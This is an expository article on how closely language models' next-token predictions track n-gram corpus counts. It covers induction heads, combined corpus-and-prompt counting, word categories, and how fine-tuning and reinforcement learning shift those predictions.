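Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models end up about as correlated with 5-grams as smaller ones, or slightly more, but their correlation with word frequencies and short n-grams falls much further. Overall, larger models end further from n-gram predictions, and their remaining resemblance to those predictions depends more on longer n-grams.

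Two studies from 2026 found the same drift while testing how well language models predict the time people spend reading each word. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reports that Pythia's correlation with bigrams and trigrams peaks at about step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, around when the models' fit to reading times also peaks.

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Chinese models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. By the end of training, the largest model's correlation with trigrams had fallen from its peak by 0.19 on both a detective novel and news reports, and by 0.32 on encyclopedia-style passages. The trigram counts came from Chinese Wikipedia rather than the models' training text. That mismatch probably doesn't explain the decline,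 since the correlation fell furthest on the encyclopedia-style passages, which most resemble Wikipedia.

The differences are greatest for rare words. Michaelov and Levy cite work by Oh and Schuler in which stronger models gave rare words, especially nouns and adjectives, higher probabilities than weaker models did. A count table contains few examples of such words, but a strong model can often infer them from earlier text. Chang and colleagues give an example from an advertisement for fastlane, a tool for releasing mobile apps. After using the name once, the advertisement reads "handles tedious tasks so fast", and the next token is "lane". That token is unlikely given only the last few words, but the earlier mention makes it easy to predict.

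"Lane" was also a token whose loss rose substantially at some point in training. Chang and colleagues found such increases more often for tokens with a low 5-gram probability. They describe models as learning n-grams early in training, then gradually refining their predictions for improbable n-grams.

Names are another likely source of disagreement. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier work on English found that larger models predict names more easily than people's reading times would suggest. Michaelov and colleagues included few names among their test words, so n-grams may explain less of the variation in ordinary text than in their regression.

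Michaelov and colleagues note that scores on standard benchmarks mostly rose after the models' correlation with 5-grams had peaked. This timing suggests that benchmark performance depends largely on what models learn after the peak, though it doesn't show that they have to learn 5-grams first. None of these studies tested a model with more than 12 billion parameters. If the trend with size continues, n-grams explain a smaller share of the variance in the much larger models of 2026.

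## Which predictions do corpus counts leave unexplained?

On Wikipedia, Nguyen's model and a fixed backoff rule had different top predictions at 56% of positions. Some of these differences arise because the next token depends on text further back than the last few tokens. Transformers often handle such cases by counting within the prompt, which accounts for part of what corpus counts leave unexplained. The rest may come from patterns over groups of similar words or from computation that no table can replace, and there is evidence for both.

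### Where the last few tokens are not enough

| Text so far | Next token | What the last few tokens suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan and Mary went to the store. N | athan | Nathan, Nancy and other names |
| The ferries to the island | are | "is", which is more common after "the island" |
| London is the biggest city in | England | any country or region |
| 4718 + 2593 = | 7311 | any number |

The first example comes from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). Given only "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy", as a bigram table would. After the sentence about Nathan and Mary, it gives "athan" a much higher probability. In the second example, the verb has to agree with "ferries", and if a few more words followed "island", no table would cover a long enough context to include that noun. The third comes from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). A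 3-gram model uses only "city in" to predict the next word, so it ignores "London". In the fourth, the corpus may not contain the sum at all, and backing off to a shorter context gives the results of other sums.

Ordinary sentences are often new. In December 2023, a Google search found no exact match for "I was born in London and studied at Queen Mary", although the sentence is true of tens of thousands of people. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that 6% of the bigrams and 31% of the trigrams in held-out Wikipedia text never occur in the training text. An unsmoothed trigram table therefore gives the actual next word a probability of zero nearly a third of the time. Models trained on this text reuse its short phrases more than people do, but 17–22% of the trigrams they write, and most of the 5-grams, are not in it.

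### Counting within the prompt

A transformer can complete "Nathan" with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It relies on another head in an earlier layer:

1. At the first "athan", the earlier head attends to the token before it and adds the information "the previous token was N" to the running vector.
2. At the second "N", the induction head searches for positions with this information, so it attends to "athan".
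3. It then adds a vector that raises the logit of "athan".

If the current token has occurred several times, the head can divide its attention among all the tokens that followed it. For example, the prompt could be the whole ferry corpus followed by another "at". "Noon" has followed "at" three times and "six" once, so equal attention to those four tokens gives "noon" a weight of 0.75 and "six" a weight of 0.25. This is the n-gram estimate from the first section, except that the counts come from the prompt.

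To do this, the network needs to store only the procedure in its weights, not any record about ferries. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the procedure to using a variable in a computer program, because it can repeat a phrase even if the model never saw those words together in training. A corpus table would need a separate record for every possible pair of words, and the right weights for those records would change from one document to the next.

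Induction heads can also do something like smoothing. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove that a two-layer transformer can give every earlier position a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens in its history. Suppose the prompt is the ferry corpus followed by "the train stops at", and each match in a two-token history multiplies the weight by 10:

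| Two tokens before the earlier position | Positions | Weight of each | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops at | 1 | 100 | noon |
| leaves at | 3 | 10 | noon twice, six once |
| neither token matches | 22 | 1 | other tokens |

The weights add up to 152, so "noon" gets a probability of 0.79, "six" 0.07, and the other tokens 0.14 in total. Exact counting would give "noon" 1. In transformers trained on random sequences with this kind of structure, D'Angelo and colleagues found the attention patterns their proof predicts.

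Larger models depend on these heads too, at least on artificial tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled the induction heads in three language models predicting synthetic sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and to somewhat above chance in the one with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

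Repeated bigrams give a measure of how often ordinary text offers such opportunities. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of tokens in their training text completed a bigram that had already occurred in the same context, or 52.5% when they also counted pairs of similar tokens. Induction heads probably account for a smaller share, because the earlier text can contain different continuations of the same token, as the ferry corpus does for "at". Many of the repeated bigrams are common phrases such as "of the", which corpus counts also predict.

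Copying nevertheless explains much of the benefit of a longer context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) tracks the loss at each position in 512-token passages throughout training. Researchers often measure learning from context by how much the loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens. In an ordinary model with a billion parameters, this measure improves suddenly during training. Şahin and colleagues trained a second model in which tokens that complete a repeated bigram didn't count towards the loss, and the sudden improvement did not occur. It also disappeared in the ordinary model when they left those tokens out of the measurement.

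### Learning an invented language from the prompt

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a prediction comes from the corpus or the prompt. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by giving each prompt its own invented language. A random automaton with 4 to 12 hidden states generates each language. In every state, one to four symbols are equally likely to come next, and the chosen symbol determines the next state. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton. None of the test automata occurred in training, so the model had to learn each test language from the prompt.

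They then measured the total variation distance between a 12-layer transformer's predictions and those of several other predictors, over the first 100 symbols of each test prompt:

| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| Learned reweighting of in-context counts | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model counted from the prompt | 0.21 |
| Algorithm that tries to reconstruct the automaton | 0.31 |
| True probabilities of the language | 0.36 |

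The learned reweighting is a small neural network. Its only inputs are the overall symbol frequencies and the distributions of symbols that have followed the last symbol and the last two symbols. A two-layer transformer was slightly closer to a 2-gram model (0.20) than to a 3-gram model (0.25), so greater depth seems to allow longer matches.

The 0.16 may overstate how similar the methods are, because the reweighting network was trained on the same prompts and with the same loss as the transformer. The plain 3-gram model had no such training but was still closer to the transformer than the reconstruction algorithm was. The attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer also suggest counting. Heads in the second and third layers attend to the previous symbol, and the head in the fifth layer attends to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. That head doesn't favour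 positions where the automaton was in the same hidden state, which one might expect it to do if the model were reconstructing the automaton.

In-context counts also help with natural language. Akyürek and colleagues gave models with 340 million parameters fixed heads that use these counts, and perplexity on ordinary text fell by up to 6.7%, a drop in loss of about 0.07 nats.

### Combining the corpus and the prompt

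If corpus counts mainly lack information from the prompt, then adding in-context counts should close most of the gap to a neural model. Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, tested this with a system called Induction-Gram. It looks for the longest match with the end of the text, both in a corpus (using Infini-gram) and in the preceding text, up to 1,024 tokens. With Llama-2's tokens, it chooses between them as follows:

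- If the corpus match is the longer one and exceeds nine tokens, it uses the corpus counts.
- If the match in the prompt is at least as long and exceeds nine tokens, it uses the counts from the prompt.
- In all other cases, it counts what followed similar histories in the prompt.

In the last case, a history with a similarity of 0.76 adds 0.76 to the count of the token after it. A small transformer with three or four layers computes the similarities. It learned from a larger language model which histories lead to similar predictions, so Induction-Gram isn't purely a counting method.

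The table shows how often each method's top token was the actual next token, as a percentage:

| Corpus | Test text | Corpus counts alone | Induction-Gram | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, 19 million tokens | Pile | 13.2 | 39.6 | 64.4 |
| OpenWebText, 10 billion | Pile | 27.1 | 42.1 | 64.4 |
| Pile, 383 billion | Pile | 49.2 | 50.3 | 64.4 |
| Pile, 383 billion | FineWeb | 39.3 | 38.0 | 57.1 |
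| Pile, 383 billion | BabyLM | 33.5 | 49.4 | 62.2 |

The largest gain, 26 percentage points, is in the first row, where the corpus is tiny and unlike the test text. Matching similar histories in the prompt already gives 38.5% there without any corpus. With a large corpus from the same collection as the test text, the prompt adds only 1.1 points. On FineWeb, Induction-Gram does slightly worse than the corpus counts alone, probably because it ignores every corpus match of nine tokens or fewer. Combining both sources at each position might work better than always picking one.

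Even with the largest corpus, Induction-Gram is 13 to 19 points behind Llama-2 7B. Llama-2 was trained on about five times as much text, so counts from a larger corpus might narrow the gap a little. The gap is presumably wider for the neural models of 2026, which are much stronger than Llama-2.

### Could categories of words fill the gap?

Nguyen speculates that large models apply similar rules to categories of words instead of exact tokens. A rule such as "a verb of departure, then 'at', then a time of day" would cover "ferry departs at", which doesn't appear in the ferry corpus. Categories would also make the table far smaller. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token histories, but 500 categories allow only 250,000. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) makes a similar argument for artificial languages built from hidden symbols.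 A learner that uses these symbols needs examples of far fewer contexts than one that counts exact n-grams, and an ideal learner can discover the symbols from correlations between tokens alone.

Transformers seem to learn categories early. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses an invented language in which every word in category P comes before a word in category Q. Each category has four subgroups, and words in one subgroup of P occur only with words in the matching subgroup of Q. The model's embeddings separated P from Q by step 24,000, split each category in half by step 69,000, and showed all the subgroups by step 134,000. The transformer therefore learned the general pattern before the subgroup rule. An exact bigram table would never give probability to a Q word from the wrong subgroup, because no such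 pair occurs. The finished model is less informative, since bigram counts are enough to follow the subgroup rule.

There is also evidence from natural language. In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) taught language models a new noun in one kind of sentence and tested them on another. The models could use a noun learned as the object of "spray" as the subject of "was sprayed", apparently because their embeddings group nouns by meaning. They did worse when the transfer required a general rule about active and passive sentences that went beyond verbs they had seen in both forms, and tended to generalise from word order instead.

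Looser matching also worked better for Induction-Gram. On FineWeb, similar histories in the prompt gave the right token 28.3% of the time, compared with 19.6% for exact matches. But a neural network groups the histories, as one does in Pather's experiment with Shakespeare's plays. Sorting words into categories has the same problem, because it already requires some understanding of the sentence. For example, "leaves" can be a verb or the plural of "leaf".

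A fair test would have to fix the categories in advance, because categories chosen to fit a network's predictions could match any network perfectly. Nguyen leaves finding suitable rules to future work.

### Predictions that require computation

A table of all sums of two ten-digit numbers would need about 10^20 entries. The method children learn at school needs only 200 records, one for each combination of two digits and a possible carry, plus a procedure for choosing the right digits at each step. A count table lacks that procedure. If a model writes out its working, many of the tokens may be easy to predict from nearby text, even though no corpus contains the final result.

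*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (2026) proves a related result for an artificial language with nested structure. A model without working memory needs a context that grows in proportion to the length of the text, but a model that can store intermediate results can reproduce the language exactly with memory proportional to the logarithm of that length.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was probable text and 47% when the answer was very improbable. Text frequencies can't explain the 47%, because they would favour other answers. But they evidently still affect the model, since its accuracy was almost twice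 as high when the answer was probable. The model also used more reasoning tokens for improbable answers.

Other tasks combine stored associations with computation. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the right answer is "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. A corpus table might link Egypt to Cairo, but it would also link Egypt to the Nile and the pyramids, and the model has to work out from the examples that the answer should be a capital. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks of this type. Their model with suppressed copying answered 19.5% of questions correctly, about the same as the ordinary model (20.6%). When none of the examples in the prompt contained the right answer, the model with suppressed copying did better (22.1% against 15.1%), so induction heads can't be the main explanation for these answers. Switching off Engram's table did much less harm to reading comprehension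 than to factual recall, which fits this.

The predictions that remain unexplained probably include some where many words would fit and others where the model has to derive a single right answer. Categories plausibly explain the first kind, where the model only has to spread its probability sensibly among the words that fit, but they explain much less of the second. Nobody appears to have measured how many predictions are of each kind.

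### Chat and reasoning models

Chat and reasoning models receive further training after they learn to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, they imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, they get a reward for results such as a correct solution or an answer people prefer. This reward doesn't depend on how common the text is, so it might move their predictions away from corpus frequencies. No study appears to have measured this directly by comparing a model's predictions with corpus n-gram counts before and after such training.

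*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that Pythia models and Infini-gram gave to TriviaQA answers. The correlation peaked partway through training, then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the models' improvement on TriviaQA came after that peak. The paper also followed an 8-billion-parameter model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but didn't repeat the n-gram comparison for those stages.

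Comparing a model with its original version gives an upper limit on how much reinforcement learning could have changed its agreement with n-gram rules. If two models have different top tokens at 2% of positions in a text, their agreement with any fixed n-gram rule on that text can differ by at most 2 percentage points. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using their solutions to competition mathematics problems. The next-token distribution was almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions for one version and more than 83% for the other. Agreement with a backoff rule could therefore have changed by up to roughly 2 points for the first version and 17 for the second. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distribution at far more positions.

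When the Qwen Pilot Team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's solutions, accuracy rose towards that of the trained model. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics while the share of tokens that an n-gram rule predicts hardly changes.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that almost all of the new first choices were already among the original model's top five tokens, and that the changes came mainly where that model had been uncertain. How often training promotes unlikely tokens depends on the method. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), one method promoted tokens with an original probability below 0.001 more than ten times as often as the other methods did.

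Chat models may use common phrases even more often than the models they come from. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) measured originality by how little of a text consists of word sequences that also occur on the web. Models' scores fell by an average of 30.1% after training on human preferences. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that chat models also repeat themselves across separate answers. When a model continued the same short prompt many times, its most common 10-grams appeared in 60% of the continuations on average.

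Yet further training seems to make the probabilities themselves less faithful. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models can produce random outcomes with requested probabilities. For OLMo 2, the total variation distance from the requested distribution was 0.236 before further training and rose at each stage, reaching 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

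These findings are compatible if further training raises the probability of the model's top token. Suppose that after "at", the corpus gives "noon" a probability of 0.75 and "six" 0.25, and the original model gives them 0.70 and 0.30. If further training changes the model's probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the total variation distance from the corpus grows from 0.05 to 0.24. The top token is still "noon", and the model now writes the more common phrase almost every time. Top-token agreement could therefore stay the same or rise while total variation distance increased, so a study of chat models would need to report both.
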